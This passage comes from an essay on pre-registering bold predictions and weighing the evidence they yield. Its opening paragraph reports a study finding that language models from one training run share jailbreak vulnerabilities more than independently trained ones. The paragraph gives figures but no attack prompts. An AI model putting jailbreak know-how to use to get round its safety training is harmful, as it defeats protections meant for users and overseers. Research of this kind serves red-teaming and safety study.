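Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fixed their predictions before each experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a study of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Two models from the same training run were more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than two models trained separately on the same data. The difference in correlation was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. A prediction that there would be some difference at every size would have succeeded, but a bolder prediction that it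 would shrink with each increase in size would have failed.

### The costs of bold predictions

Narrow predictions fail more often. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the ranges its researchers registered for six existing models' average scores on 12 simple tasks, such as putting a verb into the past tense. None of the 12 results fell inside its range. The paper counts six as clear failures and six as partly confirmed. But all 12 results were higher than predicted, so one mistake may have affected every task, and the misses shouldn't count as 12 independent pieces of evidence. If the researchers had predicted only that the scores would be above zero, they would have been right every time but learned much less.

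A forecaster with a true theory can still get a good question wrong. In the invented example, the forecaster's prediction of a score of at least 68 has a 30% chance of failing, which would give 1.5 bits of evidence in the critic's favour. With four independent questions of the same kind, the chance that the total evidence favours the critic falls to about 8%. Registering several bold predictions is therefore safer than registering only one, as long as they don't all depend on the same assumption.

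Good questions can also be scarce. Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding any beyond their Olympiad bet that tested their deeper disagreements. People who search hard for a question on which their theories differ may end up with one that is central to neither theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. Every theory had to make a prediction about every experiment, so some supporters needed extra assumptions to produce one and had little confidence in it. Compromising on the choice of experiments could also lead to tests of side issues.

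Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The sample included only people who had finished a project, so it leaves out collaborations that collapsed.

A question can separate two theories very well and still be almost irrelevant to the claim people care about. Suppose the forecaster and the critic also disagree about whether AI is dangerous, and the prediction of a score of at least 68 comes true. This result favours the forecaster's theory of progress over the critic's by 2.2 bits. But suppose the forecaster's theory has a 55% chance of being true if AI is dangerous and a 45% chance if it isn't, and that the critic's theory is true whenever the forecaster's is false.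 The high score then has a probability of 45% if AI is dangerous and 40% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, so the result provides only 0.19 bits of evidence that AI is dangerous.

These figures are invented, but in the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, which gives some reason to think the real connection is weak. Before registering a prediction, forecasters should calculate the expected evidence for the claim they want to support, as well as for the theory that produced the prediction.
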